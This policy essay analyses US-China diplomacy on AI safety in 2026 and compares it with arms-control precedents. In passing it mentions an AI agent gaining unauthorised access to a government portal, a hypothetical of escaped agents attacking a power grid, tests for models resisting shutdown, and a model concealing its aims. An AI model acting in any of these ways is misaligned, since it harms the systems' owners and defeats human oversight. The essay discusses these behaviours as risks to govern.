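Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May both endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared the two governments' accounts of that meeting and found that Washington and Beijing meant different things by the phrase.

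Their September texts on AI, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are closer to each other. The two countries set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Since the American term covers AI in general, neither name commits the two countries to discussing superintelligence in the strict sense. It is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

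Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say that either country would hold back a model that failed a test.

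Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions.

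President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). Bessent described a broader understanding, but the Trump administration has not explained whether a person must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

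Both governments could keep all these promises while their companies built superintelligence as fast as possible. Bessent separated the military understanding from the race, in which he said the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Neither government appears to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

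### What each side says about slowing down

Shortly before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He had also called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

Trump's tone changed after the November midterm elections. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", but rejected rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, as The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports. After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. These remarks leave room for tests and incident reports, which cost companies little, but much less room for a limit that would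 make the leading American companies wait.

Trump also claimed in the CBS interview that China has no guardrails. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that China has built a fairly complete system of AI regulation, including rules for humanlike AI and for agents. Trump is therefore wrong about regulation in general. But the rules Xiao mentions govern particular kinds of AI, and she does not claim that they limit how quickly Chinese developers may improve their models.

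On 14 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the calls by Amodei, Musk and others to slow AI down. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. He called for open and inclusive development and warned against threat narratives and malicious competition, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. An editorial in the same newspaper called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" because he had called for both a slower pace and restrictions on China.

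Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), says that if the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while denying it computing power, Chinese officials will ask what they are supposed to be cooperating in. The answer depends on the kind of limit. The United States would keep its advantage if both countries froze their present stocks of chips, but China could catch up if both stopped at the same level of capability.

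Chinese scholars who favour cooperation mostly mean that the two countries should manage risks together. Xiao thinks that competition in AI does not have to be zero-sum, though she doubts that the US federal government will act. In May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Wu Xinbo, who heads Fudan's Institute of International Studies, wants officials to carry out what the presidents have agreed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). None of them asks China to slow down in these statements.

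Other Chinese commentators distrust the talks themselves. In July, some argued that Washington had proposed them because it feared China was gaining the advantage, Asia Times reported. Bessent had given nearly the opposite explanation in May, saying he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

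### Congress after the midterms

The Financial Express article *"China has no guardrails"* describes the midterms as a sweeping victory for the Democrats, and Trump said he was ready to work with them on AI safeguards. Some Democrats want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote in late November that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027.

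The new Congress could pass American limits more easily than it could secure Chinese ones, because only the president can negotiate with Beijing. He could also veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and therefore support from both parties. Trump could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but a later president could abandon it, as Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran. Chinese leaders would have to consider that before giving up anything they could not easily rebuild.

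### Three precedents

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to the production of bomb material. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

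The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the United States destroying its bombs before governments worked out the controls. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch asked the Soviet Union, which was behind, to stop and submit to inspection while the United States kept its weapons for the time being. China could see a similar demand in a proposal to cap AI while American chip controls remain. But Stalin already had a bomb programme under way and might have refused any plan, so a better order of steps might not have saved Baruch's.

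The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that governments can secretly break a ban that has no inspections. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

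A promise not to build superintelligence could fail if only spies checked it, as the Soviet promise not to develop biological weapons did. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspected a weapons programme for years, but they learned its true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted the violation in 1992.

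The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles is more encouraging. Soviet leaders had long regarded foreign inspectors as spies, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to thirteen years.

At the Soviet factory in Votkinsk, workers still made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors measured what left the plant and could X-ray it to tell the two apart. Inspectors of data centres would similarly have to tell banned training from permitted use, but a calculation is much harder to examine than a missile.

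The treaty shows that hostile nuclear powers can accept intrusive inspection when both want the result, but reaching agreement may take years. Ronald Reagan proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, and the two countries agreed six years later, after a change of Soviet leader. Both could also give up the missiles because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A government that considered superintelligence decisive would see no comparable substitute for it.

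### How AI differs from these weapons

Governments ran the nuclear and biological weapons programmes, but private companies build the leading AI systems. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to restrain businesses with investors, customers and political influence. Private development would help an agreement in one way, because companies that sell their models and recruit in public reveal more about their work than a secret weapons laboratory does.

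AI also has much greater civilian value than missiles. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on housing or health care, while one that gives up advanced AI loses a technology that might cure diseases and make it rich. They conclude that AI disarmament is a "nonstarter". Their argument is convincing against giving up AI altogether, but weaker against limiting further progress, since people could keep using existing models.

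An agreement could be easier because a country that secretly built superintelligence would endanger itself too. A government that feared its own superintelligence would have a reason to comply even if nobody was monitoring it, whereas a hidden missile threatens mainly its owner's enemies.

Fear of losing control would make cheating less attractive, but the Soviet biological programme suggests that inspection would still be necessary. Its scientists worked on smallpox and plague, which could have spread back to their own country, and the government continued the programme after the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Officials may accept a danger to their own people if they think they can contain it.

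### Small steps that could lead to limits

Shared safety research would require relatively little of either government. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and jointly proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Their proposal comes close to a limit on recursive self-improvement, but the scientists could not bind their governments.

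Bessent's exchange of testing methods could help turn such principles into rules. If both countries used the same test for whether a model resists being shut down, they could later agree to stop training any model that failed it. They would first need to agree on what counts as failure, which is easier to discuss before a particular company stands to lose money.

One objection is that methods for making a model more reliable also make it more useful, including to an army. Test results can also reveal how close a rival is, which can make a close race more dangerous. And in September the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, which China's commerce ministry denied. The two countries could reduce these risks by sharing the tests but running them at home. Each would then have to trust the other's results,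 unless inspectors could watch.

The incident channel would be most useful if one country mistook an AI system's actions for a deliberate attack. If agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power grid, officials in Washington could explain what had happened and help stop the agents. Over time, the reports could also give both governments a common record of failures, and the governments could use a shared definition of a serious incident to decide when a training run should stop.

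The channel currently has no public definition of that kind. In 1971, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A channel also helps only if the other government answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments may be even less willing to report incidents that embarrass their own companies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and it is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such a case.

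The proposed joint laboratory is far more ambitious. Goldstein and Salib argue that because a model can be copied at almost no cost, the follower would catch up immediately if the leader shared its best model, and neither would gain a decisive advantage. But a government could promise to share and secretly keep a better model. To prevent this, Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to build the world's best AI laboratory together, so that each would know it had access to the most advanced models.

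The laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it and help it acquire the world's largest stock of computing power. It would train one basic model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country that could run ten thousand times as many copies as its rival would still dominate.

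The proposal addresses the main reason to race. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if sharing reduced the winner's advantage between two equal states from 1 to 0.2, each would pause whatever its rival did as long as the harm from losing control was above about 1. Without sharing, the harm would have to be above 8.9. Goldstein and Salib also expect a joint laboratory to take more care over safety, because neither country would fear falling behind.

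The laboratory might still bring superintelligence sooner, because it would combine the best researchers and the most chips, and would have to stay ahead of every other company to reassure both governments. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba would keep competing with it unless the two governments restrained them too. If the governments did restrain them, the laboratory could slow down safely, but the governments would by then have agreed to most of what a slowdown requires.

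Each country would receive the joint model and could still secretly try to improve it, starting from the frontier instead of years behind. The United States would also have to share computing power that it now tries to keep from China. A smaller joint laboratory that worked only on safety would avoid most of these problems, but it would do little to remove the reason to race.

### What could change either government's mind

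A serious incident might persuade both governments that they have more to fear from AI than from each other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that fatal errors by military AI would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would prefer governments to work out in advance how such errors could start or escalate a war.

Earlier disasters quickly led to agreements, but of limited scope. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they continued testing underground and kept expanding their arsenals. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, but the agreement did not limit the building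 of reactors. After an AI disaster, governments might likewise improve the incident channel without limiting the pace of development.

The two governments might also blame each other. Bessent said in November that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents show that this is wrong. If a Chinese model caused a serious attack, American officials who share his view would probably respond by spending more on American models and tightening chip controls. A government whose own system had escaped might hide it, as Soviet officials hid the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk.

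Officials in either country would find it harder to dismiss evidence as propaganda if their own researchers could reproduce it. Suppose American researchers found that training made a Chinese open-weight model conceal its aims, and published their method. Chinese researchers could repeat the experiment on their own computers without having to trust the Americans. Similar results in several models would give officials in both capitals a better reason to fear losing control of AI than a warning from a rival's chief executive would.

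Other events could make agreement less likely. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the American chip rules of 16 November, and the stricter bills in Congress would add to that grievance. A crisis over Taiwan could end the talks. Proof that AI gave one side a large military advantage while remaining under that side's control would be even harder to overcome, because it would make finishing first more valuable without giving either government more reason to fear building superintelligence.
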